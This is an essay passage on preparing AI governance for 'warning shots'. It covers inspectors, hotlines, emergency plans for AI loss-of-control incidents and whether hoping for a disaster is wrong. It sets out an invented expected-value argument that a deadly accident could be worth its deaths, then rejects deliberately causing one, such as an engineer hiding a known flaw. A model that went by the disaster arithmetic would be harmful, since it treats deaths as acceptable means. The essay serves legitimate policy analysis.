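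Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government place inspectors inside AI companies, staff a hotline with experts, write emergency plans with agreed triggers and hold regular drills. OpenAI's staff might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June if a plan had required it, but the decision was left to whoever was on call. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that other fields built their emergency systems over decades, often after focusing events, whereas AI governance needs them before such an event.

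Plans for AI are still incomplete. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches types of incident to proportional responses, but it doesn't cover how to detect or verify an incident or how countries would work together. Plans also need money after attention fades, as the US mask stockpile did after 2009.

### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Some campaigners object that it is callous to hope for a disaster because it would make their work easier. The people killed would not have agreed to die for a change in policy, and the disaster might not bring one about.

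Someone who expects human extinction could answer this objection with arithmetic. Suppose a disaster that killed 1,000 people had a one-in-ten chance of producing a reform that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the disaster would save an expected 8 million lives. These numbers are invented, but the expected lives saved would exceed the deaths even if the chance of reform or its effect were much smaller, so the objection is hard to defend on arithmetic alone.

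But hoping for a disaster doesn't make one happen, and choices that could make one more likely are much harder to defend. An engineer who believed the arithmetic might leave a known flaw unreported so that it would cause a useful accident. That would put people in definite danger for the sake of a reform that usually hasn't followed past disasters. It would also hide the evidence a regulator needs to act before an accident.

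People who write about preparing for warning shots generally say that nobody should cause one. They can reasonably plan for moments when officials are paying attention, which may follow a demonstration, a resignation or an election as well as a disaster. Most of this preparation is useful even if no such moment comes, because a reporting system or an inspector can also prevent accidents.
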